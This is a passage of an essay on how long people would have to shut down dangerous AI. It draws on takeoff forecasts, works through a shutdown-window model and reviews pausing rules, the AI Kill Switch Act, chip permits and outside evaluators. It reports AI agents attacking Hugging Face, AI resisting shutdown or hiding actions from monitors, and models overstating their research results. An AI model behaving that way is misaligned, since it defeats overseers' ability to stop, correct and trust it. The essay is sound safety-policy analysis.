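Premise 4 of the argument is that people always run out of time, because dependence or resistance makes a shutdown infeasible before anyone can notice the danger, decide and act. Whether this is true depends on how fast AI improves after a shutdown becomes warranted. The 11 days OpenAI needed to recognise its own agents would be a large part of the time available if AI became hard to stop within weeks, but would hardly matter if that took decades. Forecasters have built several models of how fast AI could improve.

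### Davidson's model

Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability in research to far above it. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily take over 20% of the cognitive work in the economy, to when it could take over all of it. Davidson treated the gap between these two points as a distance and asked how fast developers would cross it.

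He measured the distance in effective compute, which counts better software as though it were extra hardware:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent on training

Effective compute doubles if developers find a way to train the same model with half the operations. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

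In his simplest calculation, effective compute grows tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. He then added complications.

| Version of the calculation | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| People do all the research | 8 years |
| The same, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI does a growing share of the research | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with uncertain inputs | 3 years |

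The third version is faster because AI that can do some research helps to build its successor, which can do more. In the last version, a tenth of the runs took less than about ten months, and another tenth took more than twelve years. Takeoff was also faster in runs where advanced AI was easier to build, so people would have less time to respond if it arrived early.

Davidson's forecasts, including his median year of 2043 for AI able to do all cognitive tasks, are now out of date. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, reports that computing power and software have both improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model uses a similar method and gives 2034 with its median inputs. Neither model's developers claim that it is a good description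 of what happens after AI has fully automated AI research, when a fast takeoff would be fastest.

Davidson's model does not include the warrant point or the feasibility limit. He says it cannot predict, for example, when AI will become better than people at deception. It also ignores the delay between developing an AI and putting it to work, so it covers what AI could do but not how much people depend on it. However, Davidson thinks AI able to do all cognitive tasks could very probably disempower humanity if it wanted to. If he is right, the feasibility limit comes no later than the end of takeoff. Even if shutdown became warranted on the first day of takeoff, the median run would leave at most three years for the whole response.

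### The feedback condition

Much of the growth in Davidson's model comes from spending and better chips, which take time. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a faster route. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, it might improve its own software so quickly that it becomes far more capable on existing chips. Whether this process would speed up or fade depends on how hard new ideas are to find.

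1. Suppose that each time the total amount of research ever done doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times. Efficiency is then 2^*r* times what it was.
2. AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips. With software 2^*r* times as efficient, those chips do 2^*r* times as much research a month.
3. The next doubling of the total takes twice as much research as the last one, because the total is now twice as large.
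4. The next doubling therefore takes 2/2^*r* times as long as the last.

If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so progress accelerates. If *r* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer, so progress slows but never quite stops. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace is constant.

If the first doubling of research takes 12 months and *r* is 1.5, the next three take about 8, 6 and 4 months. The formula would give infinite efficiency after 41 months, so it must fail at some point as software approaches its physical limits. If *r* is 0.5, the next three doublings take 17, 24 and 34 months. A modest difference in how quickly ideas run out therefore determines whether takeoff takes a few years or needs new chip factories to continue.

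The second step is the most doubtful. AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think, and some experiments may need just as much computing power even with better software. Suppose that doubling software efficiency raises the useful research done each month by only 41%, which is half a doubling. Each doubling of total research then takes 2/2^(*r*/2) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if *r* is greater than 2.

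Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to say which side of the line the real value is on. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, think the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise, and want researchers to run experiments for better evidence. Past data also come from when people did the research, so they may be a poor guide to what a million AI researchers could do.

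*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes two feedback loops that are slower than the one in software. AI could design better chips, and it could help build more of them. Those loops might keep progress going after the software loop faded, but they would involve factories and supply chains that governments can see. A software loop could run inside one company's existing data centres, where an inspector counting new chips would notice nothing unusual.

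### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model divides takeoff into three stages. In the first, AI becomes able to replace all of a leading company's programmers, a milestone called the Automated Coder. In the second, AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself until it reaches superintelligence.

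Programming matters less as takeoff goes on, because the company runs short of chips for experiments. The fastest runs depend on research taste, since a researcher with better taste learns more from each experiment. The forecasters therefore test whether each doubling of research speed would take less time than the last if only taste improved after AI had taken over the research. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the runs the doublings get shorter, and in 17% each takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The full model also lets the supply of chips grow, so takeoff can continue even where the feedback from taste fades.

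In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used the model to estimate the time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. With his inputs, it gave a 26% chance of less than one year and a 43% chance of less than three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

The forecasts have changed a lot. The December model put the arrival of a superhuman programmer about five years later than the group's previous model had, more because of corrections to the model than because of new evidence. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A government that based its timetable on these medians would have revised it twice, by more than a year each time, before it could have passed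 a law.

AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, bases its preferred estimate on how much AI speeds up programmers in AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that programmers worked twice as fast with AI as without it, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months. He estimated that they would work 20 times as fast when an Automated Coder arrives. The gain would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

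The answer depends heavily on the speed-up from AI assumed at the start. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at four times. METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study, but thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the true speed-up were 1.1, the same calculation would give 38 months. Two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete, gave dates similar to those from the first. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods.

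The August update also lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs. The earlier version assumed that an AI would benefit from better software immediately, but a company has to train a new model to get most of the benefit. AI Futures Project says all its forecasts assume development goes as fast as technically possible, so they describe how much time people would have if nobody slowed down.

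METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 inputs where the AI Futures Model uses 33, and it projects slower progress. Its median date for AI to do more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most runs, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times more efficient by 2035, which is 10 to 23 doublings, or roughly one every 5 to 12 months on average. Extremely capable AI could still arrive within a decade, even without the most dramatic feedback.

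### Evidence from late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI was already speeding up progress by helping to build its successors, according to Amodei. He fears that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and he estimates that this would become possible between March and September 2027. His estimate assumes that the agents would behave about as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face, but be more capable. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

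The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, did much to change his mind. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

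Direct tests of AI as a researcher have been much less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its own mistakes. The models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best result achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The models' write-ups also made the results sound better than they were. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly concludes from two case studies that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, but that much of research lacks such easy checks.

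These findings are compatible with Amodei's. Suppose AI did 80% of the work of research instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed. Research would go five times as fast, which would feel like a drastic acceleration to anyone inside the company. But making the AI better at its 80% would add no more speed, so the feedback loop would not start until AI could also do the remaining 20%. The Epoch experiment tested something close to that remaining work. It covered only one technique, and a leading company would spend far more on computing, so it is better evidence that the loop had not started by October 2026 than that it will take long to start.

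Experts disagree about how fast AI will progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%. Ege Erdil put it at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that this difference matters less than it seems to, because even a 20% chance is enough to need a plan. But it matters a lot for the window, because fast and slow progress close it in different ways.

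### An illustrative window

A worked example with invented numbers shows why. In it, a "doubling" means any fixed step up in capability, and month 0 is the starting point.

- Shutdown becomes warranted after 4 doublings.
- The AI can successfully resist shutdown after 8 doublings.
- Dependence blocks shutdown at month 40, however capable the AI is by then.
- The response lag is 9 months.

If each doubling takes *d* months, the warrant point is month 4*d*. The feasibility limit is month 8*d* or month 40, whichever comes first.

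| Months per doubling | Warrant point | AI can resist | Dependence blocks shutdown | Window with a 9-month lag | Window with a 3-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Month 48 | Month 96 | Month 40 | −17 months | −11 months |
| 6 | Month 24 | Month 48 | Month 40 | 7 months | 13 months |
| 2 | Month 8 | Month 16 | Month 40 | −1 month | 5 months |

When progress is slow, the window closes because people come to depend on AI. They have more than three years to build their work around AI that isn't yet dangerous enough to shut down. By the time shutdown is warranted, they have been unable to give it up for eight months, so even an instant response would come too late. This is Collingridge's dilemma, and it arises even if the AI doesn't resist.

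When progress is fast, the window closes because the AI becomes able to prevent a shutdown. Few firms have reorganised by month 16, so a shutdown would do them little harm. But the AI gains this ability only eight months after it becomes dangerous enough to shut down, and the response takes nine months, so a faster response would solve the problem.

The window is longest at intermediate speeds. With a 9-month lag, it peaks at 11 months when capability doubles every 5 months, because resistance and dependence then set the same limit, month 40. At that lag, a usable window exists only if doublings take between about 2.3 and 7.8 months. With a 3-month lag, the range widens to between about 0.8 and 9.3 months.

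Slower progress is therefore not always safer if safety is measured by the length of the window. But a short window matters only if a shutdown turns out to be needed, and slower progress might make one unnecessary by giving researchers more time to make AI safe.

### Does dependence follow the calendar?

The result relies heavily on the assumption that dependence arrives at month 40, however capable AI is by then. Some evidence supports this. Companies' profits from AI stayed flat while models improved, and programmers who lost Fable 5 worked about as well without it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, and that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its test scores. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects AI research to accelerate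 but thinks models' weakness at learning on the job holds them back in ordinary office work. If he is right on both points, AI could become dangerous before most firms depend on it.

A more capable AI might still be quicker to adopt, because it could rewrite a firm's software to suit itself or do a whole job without anyone having to reorganise the work. Suppose each doubling of capability increases the rate at which dependence builds up by 10% of the original rate. Dependence then blocks shutdown at month 35 if capability doubles every 12 months, at month 32 if it doubles every 6, and at month 25 if it doubles every 2. With a 9-month lag, the windows are −22, −1 and −1 months. The longest possible window still occurs at an intermediate speed, one doubling every 3.6 months, but it shrinks from 11 months to about 5.

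At the opposite extreme, dependence might grow only with capability. To match the original example at 6 months per doubling, dependence would have to block shutdown after 6⅔ doublings, or at month 40. The windows are then 23, 7 and −4 months. Slower progress always gives people more time in this case, because firms don't become more dependent while they wait for AI to improve.

The truth is probably a mixture, and it may differ between industries. Programmers can change tools in a day, while a hospital has to buy equipment and train staff. The finding about fast progress is more reliable because it holds in all three versions. The finding about slow progress holds only if people keep becoming more dependent on AI that isn't getting much better. This might well happen, since the skills they have stopped using would continue to fade.

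### Moving each threshold

The other assumptions are just as uncertain. The next table shows the window in months when each one is changed separately, with the lag kept at 9 months and dependence tied to the calendar.

| Change to the example | 12 months per doubling | 6 months per doubling | 2 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −17 | 7 | −1 |
| Warranted after 2 doublings | 7 | 19 | 3 |
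| Warranted after 6 doublings | −41 | −5 | −5 |
| Resistance succeeds after 6 doublings | −17 | 3 | −5 |
| Resistance succeeds after 12 doublings | −17 | 7 | 7 |
| Dependence blocks shutdown at month 24 | −33 | −9 | −1 |
| Dependence blocks shutdown at month 60 | 3 | 15 | −1 |

Delaying resistance lengthens the window only when progress is fast, while delaying dependence does so only when progress is slower. Nobody knows how fast progress will be, so work on either one could be wasted. An earlier warrant point lengthens the window at every speed, and does so most when progress is slow, because each doubling then takes longer. Cutting a month from the response lag adds a month to the window at any speed.

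The warrant point is partly a matter of judgement, unlike the date when an AI can escape. Two people with the same evidence may place it several doublings apart because they start from different estimates of the risk or consider different downsides. In the example, someone who thinks shutdown is warranted after 2 doublings will find a window at all three speeds, while someone who thinks it is warranted only after 6 will find none. Much of the disagreement about premise 4 may therefore be disagreement about premise 1.

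The example also leaves out how dependence delays the warrant point by making a shutdown more disruptive. Including this delay would shorten the windows, especially when progress is slow and dependence has years to build up.

### When the pace changes

So far, each doubling has taken the same amount of time. The takeoff models predict that this pace will change, and either a speedup or a slowdown can close a window that seemed open.

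If the first doubling takes 6 months and the pace stays constant, the window is 7 months with a 9-month lag. If each doubling instead takes 0.7 times as long as the last, as in the most aggressive runs of the AI Futures Model, the first four doublings take 15 months and the next four take less than 4. The time between the two thresholds consists entirely of the later, shorter doublings, so the window falls to −5 months with the same lag. With a 3-month lag, the window is only about three weeks.

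If each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, as in the median case for research taste, shutdown becomes warranted at month 32. Resistance is still years away at that point, but dependence blocks shutdown at month 40, only 8 months later. With a lag of about 9 months, the window closes about a month before it opens. With a 3-month lag, it would last about 5 months.

Someone who measured the pace at the start would have expected a 7-month window in each of these cases. Even an accurate measurement of the current speed of progress is a poor guide to the time available later. If progress accelerates, most of the calendar time passes before the warrant point, when the evidence is weakest and there seems to be no hurry.

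### The same speed, different shutdowns

The size of the shutdown matters as much as the speed of progress, because larger shutdowns take longer and run into more dependence.

For one new model whose weights only the developer holds, we can usually ignore dependence, so the window in the example is 4*d* months minus the lag. With a lag of two months, about what OpenAI needed in 2026, the window is 46, 22 or 6 months at the three speeds. The shutdown would come too late only if capability doubled more than twice a month. With a lag of seven months, the time Anthropic took to find its January incident, the window at the fastest of the three speeds is only one month. Premise 4 therefore looks false for such a model unless takeoff is extremely fast or the developer is much slower than OpenAI was. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, however fast or slow progress is.

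A worldwide halt is at the other extreme. In the original example, the feasibility limit comes at most 20 months after the warrant point, however fast or slow progress is. A halt that takes three years to negotiate and enforce therefore has no window if the work begins only once the halt is warranted.

Lifland's estimates give a rough idea of the odds that a response comes too late. If a shutdown becomes warranted a quarter of the way through the period from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, AI becomes able to prevent it three-quarters of the way through, and dependence plays no part, half of the period is available for the response. A 6-month response would then come too late if the period lasts less than a year, which Lifland considers 30% likely. An 18-month response would come too late if the period lasts less than three years, which he considers 60% likely.

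These odds are too pessimistic if strong grounds for a shutdown appear before an Automated Coder does. That may already have happened for some shutdowns, since the evidence against OpenAI's internal model was sufficient in May 2026. The odds are too optimistic if an AI could resist shutdown sooner than they assume. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo discussed a scenario in which superintelligence arrives by 2030 if nobody intervenes, and he called that timeline somewhat long. If he is right, governments that need three years to agree on a worldwide halt would have to start before most of them think one is warranted.

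## Measures that would make the window longer

A government can do much of the work of a shutdown before it needs one. It can draft the order, decide who signs it and find out which hospitals would lose a tool they rely on. Each day of work it finishes in advance shortens the response lag by a day. Other measures would delay the feasibility limit by making AI easier to do without or harder to run without permission. The warrant point would come earlier if people had evidence of danger sooner.

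### Pausing before anyone is sure

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents kept running for weeks after a team first noticed something odd. The company's new procedure makes pausing the default. Staff who respond to an alarm pause the activity that caused it unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

The new rule shortens the time staff take to decide whether to pause the agents, but it doesn't help them notice a problem sooner. If OpenAI is right about how early its current monitoring would have alerted staff, those following the rule would have paused the agents before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

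The drawback is the number of false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 is dangerous. Its monitor catches every dangerous task but flags one harmless task in 1,000. Staff then get about ten false alarms a day and one real alarm every ten days. Pausing is still the right response if a dangerous task would do more than about 100 times as much harm as a needless pause, which is likely when a pause only delays one task by an hour. But the rule lets staff dismiss alarms, and people who have just dismissed 99 false ones will be quick to dismiss the next.

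Drills could help, because a manager can stage an alarm and see whether anyone stops the task. They also get people used to acting. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident at a station in Massachusetts in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until an employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Anyone there was allowed to press the button, and the danger was in plain view. An engineer who suspects that an expensive AI test has gone wrong faces a much less obvious emergency and has more to lose by being mistaken.

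### The AI Kill Switch Act

OpenAI's procedure binds only OpenAI, and its executives can drop it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack.

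The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The department would have 90 days to write the rules and would revise them every year.

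The secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that at least one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- The AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
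- The AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text requires one of four events to have already occurred, so a forecast of harm is not enough. But three of the four can occur before anyone is hurt, so the secretary would not always have to wait for a disaster.

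Any order would have to be proportionate. The secretary could order a company to suspend certain users, stop running the model, or shut the system down. When writing the rules, the department would also consider gentler steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The company would have to preserve the model's weights so that it could restart the model later.

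A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, $20 million is about 15 times its daily revenue from the system. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from the system would earn more each day than the maximum fine, so it might be able to afford to disobey, though the government could still take it to court.

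The bill would save the time officials now spend looking for a law to use. It would do less to get them information quickly, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face attack one day after realising its agents were responsible.

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to that attack and to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but its text would probably not have applied to either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. In June, officials acted on a report that researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, which is hard to fit into any of the four categories.

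The revenue test may leave another gap. Read literally, it exempts a model during its first calendar year, because nobody earned anything from it the year before. Customers depend on the model least during that first year, and a shutdown would be least disruptive then. The department could close this gap when it revises the definitions.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it became law on 31 December, the first rules would be due at the end of March 2027, about when the period Amodei considers dangerous could begin. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Senate blocked a separate shutdown bill in September. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters favoured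 requiring a shutdown capability, though voters may be less supportive of an order that takes away a tool they use.

Giella also reports an objection from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who says that AIs cannot yet seize computers and prevent people from shutting them down. He prefers mandatory monitoring. The July attack partly supports his view, because OpenAI could stop its agents as soon as it understood what they were doing. But monitoring doesn't help when a company sees the danger and decides to carry on.

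### Why Britain rejected a kill switch

In September 2026 the British government opposed a similar power, which members of both houses of Parliament had proposed. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, calls it a "last-resort power" for the state. The Cabinet Office answered that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report that the proposal could still go through Parliament but was unlikely to become law. Kokotajlo agreed that such a switch would do little to protect British people from superintelligence built in America.

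This amounts to claiming that *q*, the chance in the warrant formula that shutdown averts the harm, is close to zero when the danger comes from abroad. The claim is convincing for a hostile superintelligence or for criminals using a foreign model, but much less so for a model that makes dangerous mistakes inside British hospitals or water companies, because cutting off their access would stop the harm even if the model kept running in California.

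The government has instead sought influence over foreign developers. In October it proposed a legal clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on four guardrails. The first, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham therefore accepts the need for some way to intervene, but wants countries to provide it together. Such an agreement could greatly raise *q*, but negotiating it will take far longer than passing a British law.

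### Who may stop an AI, and on what evidence

Perez, a law professor, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes a legal problem sound like an engineering one. Stopping a system requires a technical means, someone with the authority to use it, a standard of evidence, and a decision about whose knowledge counts. Stopping an escalator requires very little of this, but chemical plant operators have to shut equipment down in the right order, and stopping one train on a railway affects the others. AI agents are even harder to stop, because several companies may each control part of the system and the agents may work around an attempt to stop them.

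Perez had two language models from different developers classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where people could have stopped it but did not, they mostly lacked legal authority or an institution to use it when the harm was informational, economic or societal. For physical harms and for agents, they mostly lacked the technical ability.

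The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to act, since an operator who stops a faulty system early may have nothing to report. Stopping the system would also have been useless in some cases, such as when thousands of people had already copied a fake video. The difference between types of harm is more informative. If that difference is real, a law like the Kill Switch Act would help most with harms that companies already have the technical means to stop, while agents would also need better engineering.

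Perez also examined 40 laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again. Lieu's bill would deal with preservation but sets no conditions for restarting. The lack of such conditions could discourage officials from ordering a stop, because a stop with no agreed way to end it is a bigger step than a two-week suspension.

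He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on, and guaranteed access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators. He also proposes preparations in case a stop fails, such as services that can run without AI.

### Chips that need permission to run

An emergency power over infrastructure would be stronger if the hardware enforced it. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could need a regular signal to keep working: "If it doesn't come in from the authorities, then the system does not operate."

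One way to build this signal is with digital signatures. The authorities would hold a secret key and use it to sign short-lived permits, and each chip would check the signature and stop working once its permit ran out. An AI that had taken over a data centre could not forge a permit without the key. The authorities could also stop an uncooperative company without sending anyone to the building. The signal would therefore delay the point at which resistance makes shutdown infeasible, and shorten the response lag.

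The length of a permit involves a trade-off between fast shutdown and tolerance of network faults. With the one-minute permits Nitzberg mentions, the authorities could stop every chip within a minute, but a two-minute fault in the network that carries the signal could also stop them all. With 30-day permits, short faults would do no harm, but chips would keep running for an average of 15 days after the authorities stopped renewing the permits. A one-day permit might suit most emergencies, though it would be slow against an AI that was already copying itself.

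Existing chips are a larger obstacle, since most would presumably never get this feature. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and all new ones needed permits, the old chips would be only an eighth of the total after three years, but there would still be as many of them as there are today, apart from those that had worn out. Governments would also have to agree on who holds the key. China is unlikely to buy chips that the US government can turn off, and a country that makes its own chips can leave the mechanism out.

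### Staying able to work without AI

Shutdown can also become infeasible because people depend too heavily on the AI. Backups and staff who are practised at working without it delay that point. They also reduce *K*, the loss a shutdown would cause, so shutdown is warranted earlier. Few other measures lengthen the window at both ends.

An organisation that takes these measures rarely gains more than it loses. The firm in the earlier example makes 100 units a day without AI and 120 with it, but would make only 90 if it lost AI after its staff had got out of practice. If staff could keep their skills by working without AI one day in ten, the firm would lose 500 units over a year of 250 working days. If it then lost AI, output would fall to 100 units a day instead of 90, which would save 1,250 units if out-of-practice staff would have taken a year to regain their skills at a steady rate. The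 practice is therefore worthwhile for the firm only if it expects more than a 40% chance each year of losing AI for a long time.

If practising one day in fifty were enough, the figure would fall to 8%. Nobody has established how much practice people need, and the answer will differ between a surgeon and a copywriter. Either way, the firm ignores the main benefit to everyone else, which is that a government can order a shutdown without doing too much harm. This is a reason to require or subsidise practice where failure would be most dangerous.

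A backup also has to be independent of whatever the authorities switch off. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the argument that British firms must also rely less on foreign technology. A British-run model would be a useful substitute if the US government withdrew an American one, but it would not help in a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI unless it was weak enough to be allowed to keep running.

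For essential services, a government could go further and forbid AI in functions that nobody can perform without it. This could harm patients, since a hospital without a good diagnostic tool may miss cancers, and the shutdown it is preparing for may never happen. A milder rule would let the hospital use the tool if it could show, by switching it off for a day, that patients would still be safe. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a step toward such rules. It would toughen security rules for health, energy and water, and would require these services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, compared with 15 days for incidents under the American bill.

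### Agreeing on triggers, and letting outsiders look

Companies and governments could agree beforehand which test results or incidents would lead them to shut down an AI, and for how long. This wouldn't reveal danger any sooner, but it would keep people from raising the standard of proof once a valuable product is at stake.

Triggers can also help rivals trust each other. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). In the earlier example of two developers, each should stop if it is confident enough that the other will. Both could be more confident if they had agreed to the same trigger and the same outsiders decided when either had reached it. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think Anthropic's statement was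 a genuine call to slow down. Such a statement would be easier to believe if the company named its trigger in advance.

The choice of judge matters because a company can pass a threshold without anyone outside knowing, as METR thinks Anthropic may have done with automated research. Amodei proposed in September that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of permanent access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this and begun working with such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

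Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies before an incident is the most direct way to learn sooner that a shutdown is warranted. METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI only after the attack. Evaluators who had been there in May might have learned about the agents' internet access at the same time as the team that noticed it. They could also have told people outside the company, unlike employees who warn their executives and are ignored.

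But the evaluators in this plan have no power to stop anything, and a company that admits them voluntarily can ask them to leave. Perez therefore wants access that regulators and evaluators can enforce. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may also come to share its outlook, so rotating them would help.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Embedded evaluators were the first of three steps in Amodei's September plan. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

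In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation at the end of November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

The speed limit is a waiting period that begins when a company has trained a model that advances the frontier. Until it ends, the company may not use the model for research on more capable AI. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

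The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and argues that Amodei proposes to slow down slightly when the driver ought to stop. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These are upper limits, because people and older models can continue the research during the waits.

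A 14-day wait could easily be too short to catch a problem like the one with OpenAI's agents, but 60 days would probably be enough even for a company as slow as OpenAI, which took 54. In the earlier example, with capability doubling every two months and a 9-month response lag, the window was one month too short. If each doubling took one new model and all research stopped during the waits, 14-day waits would leave a window of just under a month, and waits of 60 to 90 days would leave 7 to 11 months.

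Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons, each concerning a different term in the formula for warrant. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, which lowers *q*. AI will bring great benefits, which raises *K*. And he believes that people can build it safely, which keeps *p* low. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

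The first two reasons are strong objections to one country stopping alone for a long time, but weaker objections to a short halt that China joins. The third is the most open to dispute, since METR does not think Anthropic's evidence can confidently rule out misalignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry and drawing competitors towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that this strategy also draws competitors into a faster race, and that even Anthropic's own practices fall far short. He agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability.

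Anthropic's statement in June implies that lack of agreement is a bigger obstacle to a pause than lack of technical means. Agreement depends partly on what the heads of leading companies are willing to support, so Amodei's prediction that a pause is infeasible makes one less likely.

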